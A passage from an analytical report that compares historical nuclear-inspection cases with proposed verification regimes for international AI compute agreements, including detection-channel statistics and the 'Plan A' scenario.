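- From 1993 many states voluntarily reported their trade in nuclear material and equipment.
- In the mid-1990s environmental sampling became a regular part of inspections.
- In May 1997 the board approved the Model Additional Protocol, a template for agreements that states sign on top of their existing ones.

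A state with an Additional Protocol has to declare much more than its nuclear material. Its declaration must cover uranium mines, every building on a nuclear site, workshops that make centrifuge parts, and research related to nuclear fuel, even if that research uses no nuclear material. The state also has to accept complementary access.

These rules would have given inspectors access to the other three quarters of Tuwaitha. It is less clear whether they would have exposed Tarmiya. An Additional Protocol allows inspectors to ask for samples from any location, but they first need a reason to pick it, and before 1991 nobody at the agency had a reason to pick Tarmiya.

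The wider declarations have exposed some work that nobody had detected. In 2004, months after its Additional Protocol took effect, South Korea disclosed that scientists had secretly enriched a fraction of a gram of uranium in 2000.

The main weakness of the Additional Protocol is that a state can refuse to sign it. More than 140 states have one in force, but North Korea has never had one, and Syria had none when it built its reactor. Iran signed in 2003, stopped applying the protocol in 2006, resumed in 2016 and stopped again in 2021.

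Baker reports no known major failure of the IAEA system in states that have the Additional Protocol, or of the strongest verification systems for missile treaties and test bans. Each of these systems replaced a weaker one, so he argues that states should set up a limited verification system for AI early, with legal powers that they can extend once they have the political will. The history supports the idea that governments build on what exists. But they strengthened the IAEA system only after a near miss in Iraq, and even then they left the most important reform optional.

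### Iran, 2002 to 2003

On August 14, 2002, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, held a press conference in Washington. Its spokesman described two secret nuclear sites under construction, at Natanz and Arak, and front companies that bought supplies for them (Carnegie Endowment, 2012).

In September 2002 the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, asked Iran's vice president whether the reports were true. They agreed on an October visit, but it took place only in February 2003. During the visit, Iran declared two enrichment plants at Natanz for the first time. Workers had installed more than 100 centrifuge casings in a pilot plant designed for about 1,000 centrifuges, and the main plant was to hold more than 50,000. According to Arms Control Today, the program was further along than the agency had realized.

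Iran did not clearly violate its obligations by building Natanz in secret. It had never accepted the 1992 rule on early notice, so it only had to describe a new plant 180 days before nuclear material arrived. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003) faulted Iran for never reporting 1.8 tonnes of uranium it had imported in 1991. The agency had learned of the shipment by repeatedly asking the supplier, which American officials identified as China.

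Uranium that Iran imported in 1991 helped expose a larger lie about its centrifuge program. Iran said it had developed its centrifuges using only simulations and tests without uranium. In March 2003, inspectors noticed that a small cylinder of uranium gas from the 1991 shipment weighed less than it should. Iran said that 1.9 kg had leaked through faulty valves. In October, after inspectors took samples at the Kalaye Electric workshop, Iran admitted that it had used the missing gas to test centrifuges. It also admitted that the program began in 1985, not around 1997 as it had said in February.

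Inspectors might not have got those samples without outside pressure. Iran's existing agreement did not require it to declare a workshop for centrifuge parts, and Iran at first argued that only an Additional Protocol could oblige it to allow sampling there.

#### Who knew first

The opposition group still claims to have revealed Natanz. Arms Control Wonk's *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (2006), by the nonproliferation researcher Jeffrey Lewis, disputes this, relying mainly on a December 2002 article by the journalist Mark Hibbs. Western officials told Hibbs that American analysts had used satellite images and purchasing records, and had suspected an enrichment plant at Natanz for about a year. They also said the United States had given the IAEA the coordinates about six months earlier. ElBaradei confirmed the timing to the Associated Press. Lewis thinks somebody then leaked the information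 to the opposition group.

Lewis (2007), in *NCRI Still Didn't Discover Natanz*, adds that the NCRI got the site's purpose wrong, calling it a fuel production plant. An analyst at a Washington research institute was the first to identify it publicly as a centrifuge plant, in December 2002, with the help of commercial satellite images.

George Tenet, then the director of the CIA, also rejected the group's claim. In *Iraq and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), he called it "flat wrong" to say that the opposition's reports had surprised American intelligence. He had an obvious interest in saying so, since his agency was then being criticized over Iraq. But the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026) also cites former officials who say that the United States had known of at least some of the activities.

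The United States probably knew about the site first, through its own intelligence. It is less certain that the IAEA did, because "about six months" before late December is late June, only seven weeks before the press conference. Lewis offers no direct evidence of a leak to the group, which may have had its own sources. The group still had a large effect, since ElBaradei's question to the vice president referred to what the media had reported in August. The publicity gave the agency a way to ask about the site without revealing what a member state had told it.

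The IAEA's board did not find Iran in noncompliance until September 2005. The board closed its inquiry into Iran's past weapons research in 2015, and inspectors later found uranium particles at three more undeclared locations. Since then, the agency has come to know less about Iran's nuclear program. On June 12, 2025, Iran announced another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day but canceled when Israel attacked. A year later, the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was. It has carried out almost no inspections in Iran since the United States and Israel attacked again in February 2026.

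### Syria, 2007 to 2011

Syria had declared one very small research reactor, near Damascus. On September 6, 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a large building in the desert near Deir ez-Zor. The IAEA had known nothing about the site.

In April 2008, American officials explained the intelligence behind the attack. Their analysts had already noticed the building on satellite images but couldn't tell what it was, because Syria had hidden its shape behind outer walls and a false roof. In spring 2007 they obtained photographs taken inside it during construction. The officials said these showed a reactor of the same type as North Korea's, which is well suited to making plutonium. According to press accounts, Israel had copied the pictures from a Syrian official's computer.

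The United States did not brief the IAEA about a suspected reactor in Syria until seven months after Israel bombed it. Mohamed ElBaradei, the agency's director general, criticized the United States for waiting and Israel for bombing the site before inspectors could check the claim. By then, Syria had cleared away the ruins and put up another building on the spot.

Syria allowed one visit, in June 2008. Samples from the site contained particles of chemically processed natural uranium. Syria said the particles came from Israeli missiles, but the agency thought this unlikely because their composition and shape did not fit uranium munitions. Syria refused to let the agency return to the site or visit three others that the agency suspected were connected with it.

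Without more access, the agency had to rely on indirect evidence. The building's size and layout resembled the North Korean reactor, a pumping station could have drawn enough river water to cool a reactor, and Syria had bought suitable equipment. In May 2011, almost four years after the bombing, the agency concluded that the building was "very likely" an undeclared reactor. The next month, its board found Syria in noncompliance by 17 votes to 6, with 11 abstentions. The Security Council took no action.

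In 2025, after the Assad government fell, the agency reported that samples from one of the three other sites also contained processed natural uranium. This strengthens the evidence that there was a reactor, but nobody has publicly accounted for its fuel. No one has identified a plant where Syria could have separated the plutonium either, so it is unclear how close the project was to producing a weapon.

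### Iraq, 2002 to 2003

UN inspectors left Iraq in 1998, and for the next four years foreign governments relied on intelligence alone. In October 2002 American agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and most of them thought it had restarted its nuclear program. In December Iraq handed over a declaration of about 12,000 pages that denied all of this.

Tenet later said the American judgment was based on three kinds of information. Iraq had used chemical weapons and hidden a nuclear program before. It had never accounted for all its old weapons. Since 1998, informants, satellite images and intercepted conversations had all seemed to show that it was still hiding something.

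The claim that Iraq had biological weapons came largely from Curveball, an informant in Germany who made up a story about mobile weapons laboratories. German intelligence questioned him and passed on reports, so American analysts could not question him themselves. Other informants seemed to support his story, but American intelligence had already issued a notice labeling one of them a fabricator. CIA director George Tenet admitted that the relevant analysts had missed it.

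Some evidence at the time contradicted Curveball's account. He had described trucks driving in and out of a building near Baghdad, but satellite images showed a wall where he had placed the entrance. Some analysts attributed the wall to Iraqi deception. UN inspectors visited in February 2003 and found that the wall was real.

Satellite images played a larger part in the judgment on chemical weapons. Tenet says analysts concluded that Iraq was making them again only after seeing apparent shipments from ammunition depots. A presidential commission found in 2005 that satellites had started photographing the depots more often, which could have looked like an increase in activity.

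The nuclear claim rested heavily on aluminum tubes that Iraq had been trying to buy in large numbers since 2001. CIA analysts thought Iraq wanted them for centrifuges. Centrifuge specialists at the US Department of Energy disagreed, because the tubes were poorly suited to centrifuges and closely matched those used in an Iraqi artillery rocket.

Inspections resumed on November 27, 2002. Over the next fourteen weeks, IAEA inspectors made 218 visits to 141 sites. On March 7, 2003, ElBaradei told the Security Council that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear program, that the tubes were probably not for centrifuges, and that documents about an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were forgeries. The American-led invasion began less than two weeks later.

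The teams that searched Iraq after the 2003 invasion found that it had ended its nuclear program in 1991, and they found no stockpiles of banned weapons. "We were almost all wrong," their former leader, David Kay, told the Senate in January 2004, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Chief Saw No Imminent Threat in Iraq*. CIA director George Tenet disputed parts of Kay's testimony and asked for more time, but the final report that autumn supported Kay's main conclusion.

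The earlier failure in Iraq contributed to this one. Tenet asked in his speech whether analysts had overestimated the program in 2002 because they had underestimated it before 1991. He also cited Hussein Kamel's defection as proof of how long Iraq could hide a program. But Kamel had told UN interviewers in 1995 that Iraq had since destroyed its banned weapons, which turned out to be essentially true. Iraq had destroyed many of them secretly in 1991 and kept poor records, so it could not later prove that they were gone.

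### The five cases compared

| Case | What the state declared | First lead | Evidence on the ground | Time from lead to result | Left unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991–1995 | reactors and fuel at Tuwaitha | satellite images and defectors | photographs of the convoy, seized documents | about 6 weeks to a fuller declaration, 4 years to the crash program | some components and records, extent of foreign help |
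| North Korea, 1992–1993 | under 100 g of plutonium from one operation | samples from a declared plant | none from the suspected waste sites | 9 months to a finding of noncompliance | how much plutonium it had |
| Iran, 2002–2003 | nothing about Natanz | probably American intelligence, then an opposition group in public | visit to Natanz, samples from Tehran | 6 months from press conference to visit | later uranium traces, the plant at Isfahan |
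| Syria, 2007–2011 | one small research reactor | intelligence, including photographs from inside | uranium particles at the cleared site | about 4 years to the IAEA's conclusion | the fuel and any plutonium plant |
| Iraq, 2002–2003 | no banned weapons | informants, images and purchases, wrongly interpreted | 218 nuclear inspections that found no revived program | 14 weeks of inspections | incomplete records of destroyed weapons |

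In three of the four real programs, the first lead probably came from intelligence or defectors. The exception was North Korea, which showed inspectors material that contradicted its own account. Routine inspections of declared sites uncovered none of the other three.

Afterward, the results depended on how much access inspectors had. Iraq had to grant access in 1991 because it had lost a war and faced sanctions. North Korea and Syria refused and faced limited consequences, and the IAEA never got a full answer from either. In 2003 inspectors in Iraq had good access and reached the right conclusion about the nuclear program, but the American government did not accept it.

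The times in the table also start only at the first lead. By then, Iraq had been working on enrichment for about nine years and Iran on centrifuges for about seventeen, and Syria had probably been building its reactor for about six. A monitor that takes six weeks to confirm a tip is useful only if the tip arrives before the country has built a bomb.

#### Programs that nobody found

It would be wrong to conclude from these cases that monitors always catch a secret program in the end. A program that nobody has found can't appear in such a list, and the detection rate depends on how many of those there are:

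detection rate = programs found / (programs found + programs never found)

For the four programs here, the detection rate is 100 percent if no others existed, 80 percent if one other stayed hidden and 50 percent if four others did. The historical record doesn't show which is correct. The same problem affects Baker's finding of no known major failures, because nobody would know about a complete failure.

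The cases are also a poor guide to how common false alarms are, because a false alarm is rarely remembered unless it leads to a war. In 1998 American intelligence suspected a secret nuclear site under a mountain at Kumchang-ri in North Korea. American inspectors went there in May 1999 and found empty tunnels. Nobody outside governments knows how many other suspicions ended like this.

American intelligence was closely watching all four governments that hid programs. A state that attracted less attention might have hidden its program for longer.

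Outsiders occasionally get to check what monitors missed. After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, more than a thousand people searched the country with military support and found no nuclear program that the IAEA had overlooked since the 1990s. But that June, an Iraqi scientist, Mahdi Obeidi, led the Americans to centrifuge parts and drawings he had buried under a rose bush in his Baghdad garden in the early 1990s. Years of inspections had not found them.

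## How the channels combine, and where the combination fails

Satellites, trade records and insiders can each miss a hidden cluster of a few thousand chips. Most proposals for AI agreements therefore combine several channels. The reasoning is that the channels miss violations for unrelated reasons, so a hidden project probably won't escape all of them.

If the channels really are independent, and *d*₁, *d*₂ and *d*₃ are their detection probabilities, then:

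chance of at least one detection = 1 − (1 − *d*₁)(1 − *d*₂)(1 − *d*₃)

Three channels that each detect half of all violations would together detect 87.5 percent (1 − 0.5³) if they missed violations independently, and six would detect 98.4 percent. An agreement could then rely on mediocre channels as long as it had enough of them.

### Channels that can't reach a hidden site

A channel adds to this sum only if it can detect the violation in question. A power meter, for example, adds nothing when the violation takes place in a building without one. An average over all kinds of violation is misleading because a cheat will choose the kind that is hardest to detect.

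Koopmanschap and Barten divide the work into three problems: keeping registered chips from being used to break the rules, keeping new chips from going anywhere unregistered, and finding existing chips that nobody registered. Governments have a drastic fallback for the first two but not the third, because they can't switch off a cluster they haven't found. For the first, they can cut the power to a registered building. For the second, they can halt chip production, because one company makes the most advanced lithography machines and three make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

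All eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include measures for registered chips. Four of the proposals set a limit on training, and two of those, by Al Ramiah and colleagues and by Aguirre, include none of the listed methods for finding hidden capacity. Adding safeguards at registered sites would not change these two proposals' chance of finding a hidden site.

### Why the misses coincide

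Suppose that 30 percent of the time, something prevents all three channels from detecting violations. If each channel still detects half of all violations overall, it must detect 0.5 / 0.7, or about 71 percent, the rest of the time. The chance that at least one of the three detects a violation is then 0.7 × (1 − 0.286³), or about 68 percent.

| Number of channels, each detecting half | Independent | Blinded together 30% of the time |
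|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 64% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 68% |
| 6 | 98.4% | 70% |

If the channels share a weakness of this kind, adding more of them cannot raise the total above 70 percent. Testing each channel separately would not reveal the problem, because each would still detect half.

Several factors can weaken every channel for detecting hidden AI clusters at once. The most important is size, because a small cluster gives off less heat, uses less electricity, needs fewer purchases and employs fewer people. Another is state power, because a government that hides a cluster may also regulate the electricity company, run the customs service, watch potential whistleblowers and decide whether inspectors get in. Analysts' assumptions can also affect every channel, as they did in 2003, when a belief that Iraq was hiding weapons influenced how analysts interpreted satellite images,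 purchases and informants' stories.

The channels can all fail together, because a state that plans to cheat will study all of them and design its project to avoid them. Random failures are less of a problem, since one machine breaking down usually leaves the others running.

Dependence between channels can also help the monitors, because hiding from one channel may expose a project to another. If a government splits 10,000 chips among ten buildings, each building gives off less heat, but the project needs ten power connections and more technicians. If it puts the chips underground, it needs excavation crews and somewhere to dump the soil. Two channels that each detect half of all hidden sites, but never miss the same one, would together find every site. The designers of an agreement should therefore focus more on finding pairs of channels that are hard to evade together than on increasing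 the number of channels.

Nobody knows which kind of dependence is stronger for AI, because we have no set of known hidden clusters on which to test the channels. Baker and colleagues call for pilot programs and for red teaming, in which testers act as the cheating party. A friendly government could hide a small cluster on its own territory and let separate teams search for it, each using one channel. Repeated trials would show which channels tend to miss the same clusters.

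### One alarm, or two that agree

A hidden project has to evade every channel only if the monitors act on a single alarm. Governments usually want a second source before they accuse a rival, which considerably changes the chance that a project is caught. In the following example, each of three independent channels detects half of the hidden sites and wrongly flags 5 percent of honest ones.

| When the monitors act | Hidden sites detected | Honest sites wrongly flagged |
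|---|---|---|
| on the only channel they have | 50% | 5% |
| if any of three channels gives an alarm | 87.5% | 14% |
| if at least two of three agree | 50% | 0.7% |
| only if all three agree | 12.5% | 0.01% |

Monitors who act only when two of the three channels agree detect no more hidden sites than they would with one channel, but they falsely accuse about 7 in 1,000 honest sites instead of 50. A government can't claim both this low rate of false accusations and the 87.5 percent detection rate, because that detection rate requires acting when any one channel raises an alarm.

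### Cueing

Monitors can avoid part of this trade-off by treating an alarm as a reason to look again. In this approach, called cueing, they use one channel's finding to decide where to point another. For example, they can use a wide but inaccurate channel, such as satellite imagery, to pick out candidates for a narrow but more accurate one, such as inspection.

In the earlier example of one hidden data center among 100,000 buildings, software had a 90 percent chance of flagging the data center but also flagged about 1,000 other buildings. Suppose inspectors can visit ten buildings a year.

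| How the inspectors choose ten buildings | Chance that they visit the hidden site |
|---|---|
| at random from all 100,000 | 0.01% |
| at random from the buildings flagged by software | 0.9% |
| from 20 flagged buildings in a city that an insider correctly names | 45% |

The insider doesn't know the address and the software is wrong about nearly every building it flags, but together they give the inspectors a good chance of finding the hidden site. Cueing also passes one channel's errors on to the next. If the software misses the site, which happens 10 percent of the time, the inspectors will never visit it.

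### Updating on two reports

Cueing decides where to look. The monitors also need to work out how strongly the accumulated evidence points to a violation. The calculation is easiest with odds, where a 1 percent chance is 1 to 99:

new odds = old odds × how many times likelier the evidence is if the site exists

Suppose monitors start with a 1 percent chance that a building contains a hidden cluster. They then receive a satellite flag, which is 20 times more likely if the cluster exists, and an independent insider report, which is 10 times more likely if it exists. An inspection that would detect a real cluster 80 percent of the time then finds nothing.

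| Evidence | Multiply the odds by | New odds | Chance of a hidden cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| satellite flag | 20 | 20 to 99 | 17% |
| independent insider report | 10 | 200 to 99 | 67% |
| inspection that finds nothing | 0.2 | 40 to 99 | 29% |

Neither report alone would justify an accusation, but together they make it more likely than not that a cluster exists. Even after the inspection finds nothing, that probability is far higher than it was at the start. The monitors would have good reason to keep watching, though the host would say the inspection had cleared it.

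The factor of 10 no longer applies if the insider had seen the satellite story. An employee who reads that analysts suspect her workplace may see ordinary locked doors as signs of a secret project, and she might send the same report whether or not the cluster exists. If her report were only twice as likely with a cluster as without one, the chance that the cluster exists would rise from 17 to 29 percent, and it would stay at 17 percent if she merely repeated the story.

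Monitors should therefore ask for facts the story did not contain. They can also keep their own analysts from influencing each other. An analyst who knows that an insider has named a building may find suspicious features in an ordinary photograph, so it would be better to show the analyst that building among a dozen others without saying which one the insider named.

### The six layers as a system

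Baker and colleagues propose six layers they call "largely independent." They claim that a full version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself, with the others as backup. Satellite images and public records play only a supporting role. The table's middle column follows the paper, and the right-hand column lists weaknesses that several layers could share.

| Layer | Source of evidence | Possible shared weakness |
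|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | records of what each chip ran | back doors in hardware |
| Network taps | data passing between chips | back doors, access to the site, secure computers for analysis |
| Power meters and other analog sensors | physical measurements, compared with declared work | access to the site, secure computers for analysis |
| Whistleblower programs | insiders who come forward | few people know, or all are loyal or afraid |
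| Interviews | answers and contradictions | few people know, or all are loyal or afraid |
| National intelligence | spies, intercepted messages, hacking | partly the same people |

One layer can still work when another fails. A back door in an American chip would not affect a power meter that both sides had built and examined, and an engineer could report a violation that both devices had missed. But taps and sensors both depend on secure facilities that don't yet exist, and all three personnel layers are less effective if a project employs only a few trusted people.

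Six layers that each detect half of all violations would together detect 98.4 percent if they failed independently, but 87.5 percent if they formed three independent groups whose members always failed together. Members of a group are unlikely to fail together every time, so under these assumptions the true figure would probably lie between the two.

The layers back each other up less well against a hidden cluster. Chip features, taps and sensors can measure only the chips that carry them, so they would help only if a registry and factory monitoring made unmonitored chips hard to get. The personnel layers are also the only ones ready for use. Baker and colleagues expect that parties could probably get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress. An agreement signed today would therefore depend mainly on the personnel layers, which a small, loyal staff could defeat.

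### Uppsala's monitoring network

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a different division of labor. A permanent Global AI Monitoring Network would collect data from power grids, chip exports and cloud services, along with readings that companies volunteer. Inspectors would visit the most important sites routinely, and others when the data looked wrong or a state requested an inspection. A new organization would run both the network and the inspections. It would deal with industry much as the chemical weapons inspectorate does, and its sensor network would resemble the test-ban organization's.

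Continuous monitoring helps show where to send scarce inspectors, and central analysis makes this easier. But the test-ban network works because seismic waves cross borders, whereas most of the data in the AI network would come from inside the monitored state. A government that hides a cluster could also falsify the grid records and tell its cloud companies what to report. Chip export records are the main exception, since the seller is often in another country.

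The proposal would be stronger with a source of information that the host doesn't control. Andersson Sundén and colleagues also propose that the treaty protect national satellites from interference. This would be new for an agreement with many members, since all ten such clauses in their database come from treaties between two states.

### Plan A and the covert project

The most detailed design comes from a nonprofit group of forecasters. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a year-by-year scenario of what its authors think governments should do, not what they expect. They call it Plan A. The blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, summarizes it in *Introducing Plan A*. The United States and China would:

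1. take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, with inspectors from both countries in the factories;
2. trace existing chips through customer records and the visible signs of large data centers;
3. move the chips to licensed data centers that the other side can audit.

Inside these data centers, Plan A combines controls that make up for each other's weaknesses. It proposes removing the fast network that connects the racks, because training depends on it much more than answering users' questions does. If each rack could then send only 10 megabytes per second (an illustrative limit), a one-terabyte model update would take about 28 hours to send. Operators could still train slowly, so monitors would also regularly wipe the racks' memory. With a wipe every hour, a rack could send or receive at most 36 gigabytes before the wipe erased its progress.

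Alexander reports an estimate that the two governments could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips, leaving 1.5 percent that might be hidden. The project's own central estimate is that a competent Chinese effort, begun a year before the agreement, could divert about 0.5 percent of the world's AI computing capacity without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The 80 percent interval runs from 0.1 to 1.4 percent, so Alexander's figure is closer to a bad case than to a typical one.

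The scenario assumes about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so even 0.5 percent would give the covert project about a million. Under the MIRI draft's assumptions, a cluster that size could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 17 minutes and 10²⁷ FLOP, the loosest training limit in the eight proposals, in about 12 days.

Plan A can tolerate this because it is meant to stop a covert project from overtaking everyone else, whereas the MIRI draft is meant to prevent any training run above a fixed limit. The monitored data centers would have about 200 times as much computing power as the covert project, and their models would keep improving. Alexander writes that a covert project with 1.5 percent of the chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Monitoring that is good enough for Plan A could therefore be useless for the MIRI draft.

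The figure of a decade is a forecast of how fast a small project could improve AI, and nobody can check it in advance. One of the plan's authors still sees about a 20 percent risk that a covert project overtakes the other parties to the agreement or comes close enough to force them to respond. Plan A would also let the world's stock of chips grow. If the stock doubled, the monitors would have to halve their percentage error just to keep the number of undetected chips the same.

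In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that a scenario can't test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy needs. He notes that individual authors give Plan A only a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening, and that their analysis gives the agreement a 48 percent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. By the authors' own estimates, then, politics is a greater danger to the agreement than a cluster that monitoring misses.

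### When more assurance costs more secrets

Each added channel also tells the other side something. The War on the Rocks article argues that this can turn into a loop:

- A government demands more monitoring to be sure that its rival complies.
- The extra monitoring exposes more of the rival's secrets, so the rival insists on limits.
- The limits leave some doubt about compliance.
- Opponents of the agreement at home use the doubt to demand still more monitoring.

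Better analysis can reveal secrets as well as violations, so it doesn't necessarily break the loop. The problem is worst where permitted and forbidden work share a building. The article borrows the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe's example of a fermenter that may produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. The work inside an AI data center is just as ambiguous, although the building is much easier to see from outside.

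Openness that helps monitors at declared sites can also help covert projects that they have missed. Under Plan A, developers would by default publish their training code and algorithms so that outsiders could judge whether their models were safe. One of the plan's authors estimates that this would make about 38 percent of AI progress available to covert projects, compared with 7 percent if auditors worked in sealed facilities and reported almost nothing.

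The monitoring would also expose ordinary users. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical review, objects that taps in nearly every large data center would make it easy for governments to read what people ask AI systems. Plan A would reserve capacity for services that keep no record of users' questions, but its fullest guarantee would cover only 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide. A member of the Plan A team replied that the plan would still work if much more capacity were private, and that government surveillance could be worse without an agreement.

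The loop is a real danger, but it isn't inevitable. Governments don't always ask for more. Over several years of test-ban talks, the United States lowered its demand from twenty inspections a year to seven. Some methods also add assurance without revealing much more, such as the random checking of hashed records already described for network gateways. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* describes a version in which the secure facility reports its results only in a format agreed beforehand. Checking 2,000 records instead of 1,000 would then catch more cheating without giving the monitors anything beyond the agreed report.

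Filtering each channel separately may not be enough, because data that look harmless alone can reveal a secret when combined. Negotiators would have to judge what all the channels reveal together, including those that a rival operates without permission.

### Who decides on ambiguous evidence

When the evidence points to a 67 percent chance of a hidden cluster, someone still has to decide what to do. Let *C* be the harm from acting against an honest party and *L* the harm from leaving a real violation alone. Acting does less expected harm than waiting when:

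chance of a violation > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

A government that considers a missed violation four times as bad as a false accusation should act when the probability of a violation exceeds 20 percent, while one that considers a false accusation four times as bad should wait until it exceeds 80 percent. At 67 percent, the two governments would disagree about whether to act even if they accepted all the same evidence.

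Governments may not agree on the 67 percent either. Together, the satellite flag and the insider report multiply the odds of a hidden cluster by 200, so a government that initially saw a 0.1 percent chance would end up at 17 percent, while one that started at 10 percent would reach 96 percent. Each could accuse the other of bad faith even though both had reasoned correctly from different starting estimates.

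The required certainty should also depend on the action. Asking for an explanation does little harm to an honest party, so a 17 percent chance could justify it. Imposing sanctions or destroying equipment would require much more certainty.

Governments may also keep quiet for reasons other than the risk of exposing a source or of strengthening the accused if the accusation fails. An accusation can wreck an agreement that the accuser wants to keep, so a government may overlook a small violation to preserve it. In an agreement with many members, the accuser has to deal with the resulting quarrel while everyone benefits from having the violation exposed, so each may wait for another to speak.

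Procedures can reduce this reluctance but can't remove it. The War on the Rocks article describes a joint secretariat that compares the records and requests visits, with the parties agreeing in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what follows from it. Such rules work best when they concern visible facts, because the parties then don't have to judge anyone's intentions. For example, they could agree that any unregistered building with more than 10 MW of data center cooling gets a joint visit unless its owner explains it within a week.

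If the monitoring devices could also shut chips down, Baker and colleagues want several parties to approve any enforcement action. This would guard against abuse, but it could also let a violator's allies block the response. But if each government could act alone, one nervous leader could end the agreement over a false alarm.

Plan A leaves most of this to negotiation. In one episode, regulators disagree about whether a new training method is safe, and the two presidents argue until they agree on a ban. As a last resort, each country could destroy the other's most advanced data centers, but it would lose its own. The critical review argues that governments won't accept such a threat without a procedure for settling disputes first. It adds that nuclear deterrence relies on radars that can detect a missile launch, while the only sign of a dangerous AI project might be a judgment that experts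 dispute. The Plan A team member answered that openness and mutual vulnerability would be better than the present situation even without a fixed procedure, and invited suggestions for a better one.

The automatic triggers that Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose would spare governments from having to make an accusation, but much would depend on how sensitive the triggers were. If software tested 1,000 honest sites once a day with a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent, it would trigger 365 needless inspections a year. At 0.001 percent there would be about four, but the software would probably miss more violations. A sensible compromise would be for an alarm to lead first to a question, then to a remote check, and to an inspection only if neither explained the alarm.

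An automatic trigger also needs data, and an undeclared site doesn't send any, so somebody would still have to identify the building. A joint body could instead run agreed software on commercial satellite images and question the host about every unregistered building the software flagged. No government would then have to make the accusation or reveal its own intelligence, though the body would have to send many questions about legitimate buildings.

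### When the same model needs fewer chips

All the channels become less effective as the computation needed for a given ability falls. The following table uses the MIRI paper's estimate that this requirement falls by a factor of three each year. The detection rates are invented, and draw on Koopmanschap and Barten only for the assumption that detection gets much harder below about 10,000 H100-equivalents.

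| H100-equivalents needed for the same project | Years from now | Satellites | Trade records | Insiders | All three, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0 | 90% | 80% | 60% | 99% |
| 10,000 | about 2 | 50% | 40% | 30% | 79% |
| 1,000 | about 4 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 27% |
| 100 | about 6 | 2% | 2% | 2% | 6% |

In this example, the combined channels would almost certainly expose the project today but would probably miss it in four years. The last column also overstates the chance of detection, because it assumes the channels are independent, when the project's shrinking size weakens all three.

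A cluster that monitors miss at the start becomes more dangerous as algorithms improve, even if it never gets another chip. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, then three years from now 1,000 hidden H100-equivalents could do what would take 27,000 today. The first search therefore has to cover clusters that are still too small to matter.

Tracking new chips from the factory would work for longer. Koopmanschap and Barten expect secret factories to become feasible eventually, as simpler chips become good enough, but they expect these factories to remain easier to find than the clusters they supply. Ordinary computers might become a problem sooner. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Plan A suggests that governments might have to cap production of consumer hardware, redesign the chips so that they can't train AI, or do both, if production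 seemed likely to reach about twice its current level.

Plan A would also slow the search for more efficient methods, so that progress would come mainly from adding chips, which inspectors can guard. This would only buy time. Alexander accepts that once ordinary academic hardware can train a dangerous model, countries that don't trust each other can't make agreements, because anyone could hide a few scattered supercomputers.

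In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader objected that researchers might reach that point suddenly by publishing a much more efficient algorithm. He wanted governments to restrict the spread of such research and have American and Chinese officials watch each other's laboratories. A project member answered that limiting what researchers may say would also make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another participant noted that if officials from both countries were present when someone discovered such an algorithm, both governments would have it, and each could run it in secret on hardware too small to find. The agreement would then survive only if each government feared the result too much to run the algorithm, even knowing that the other could.
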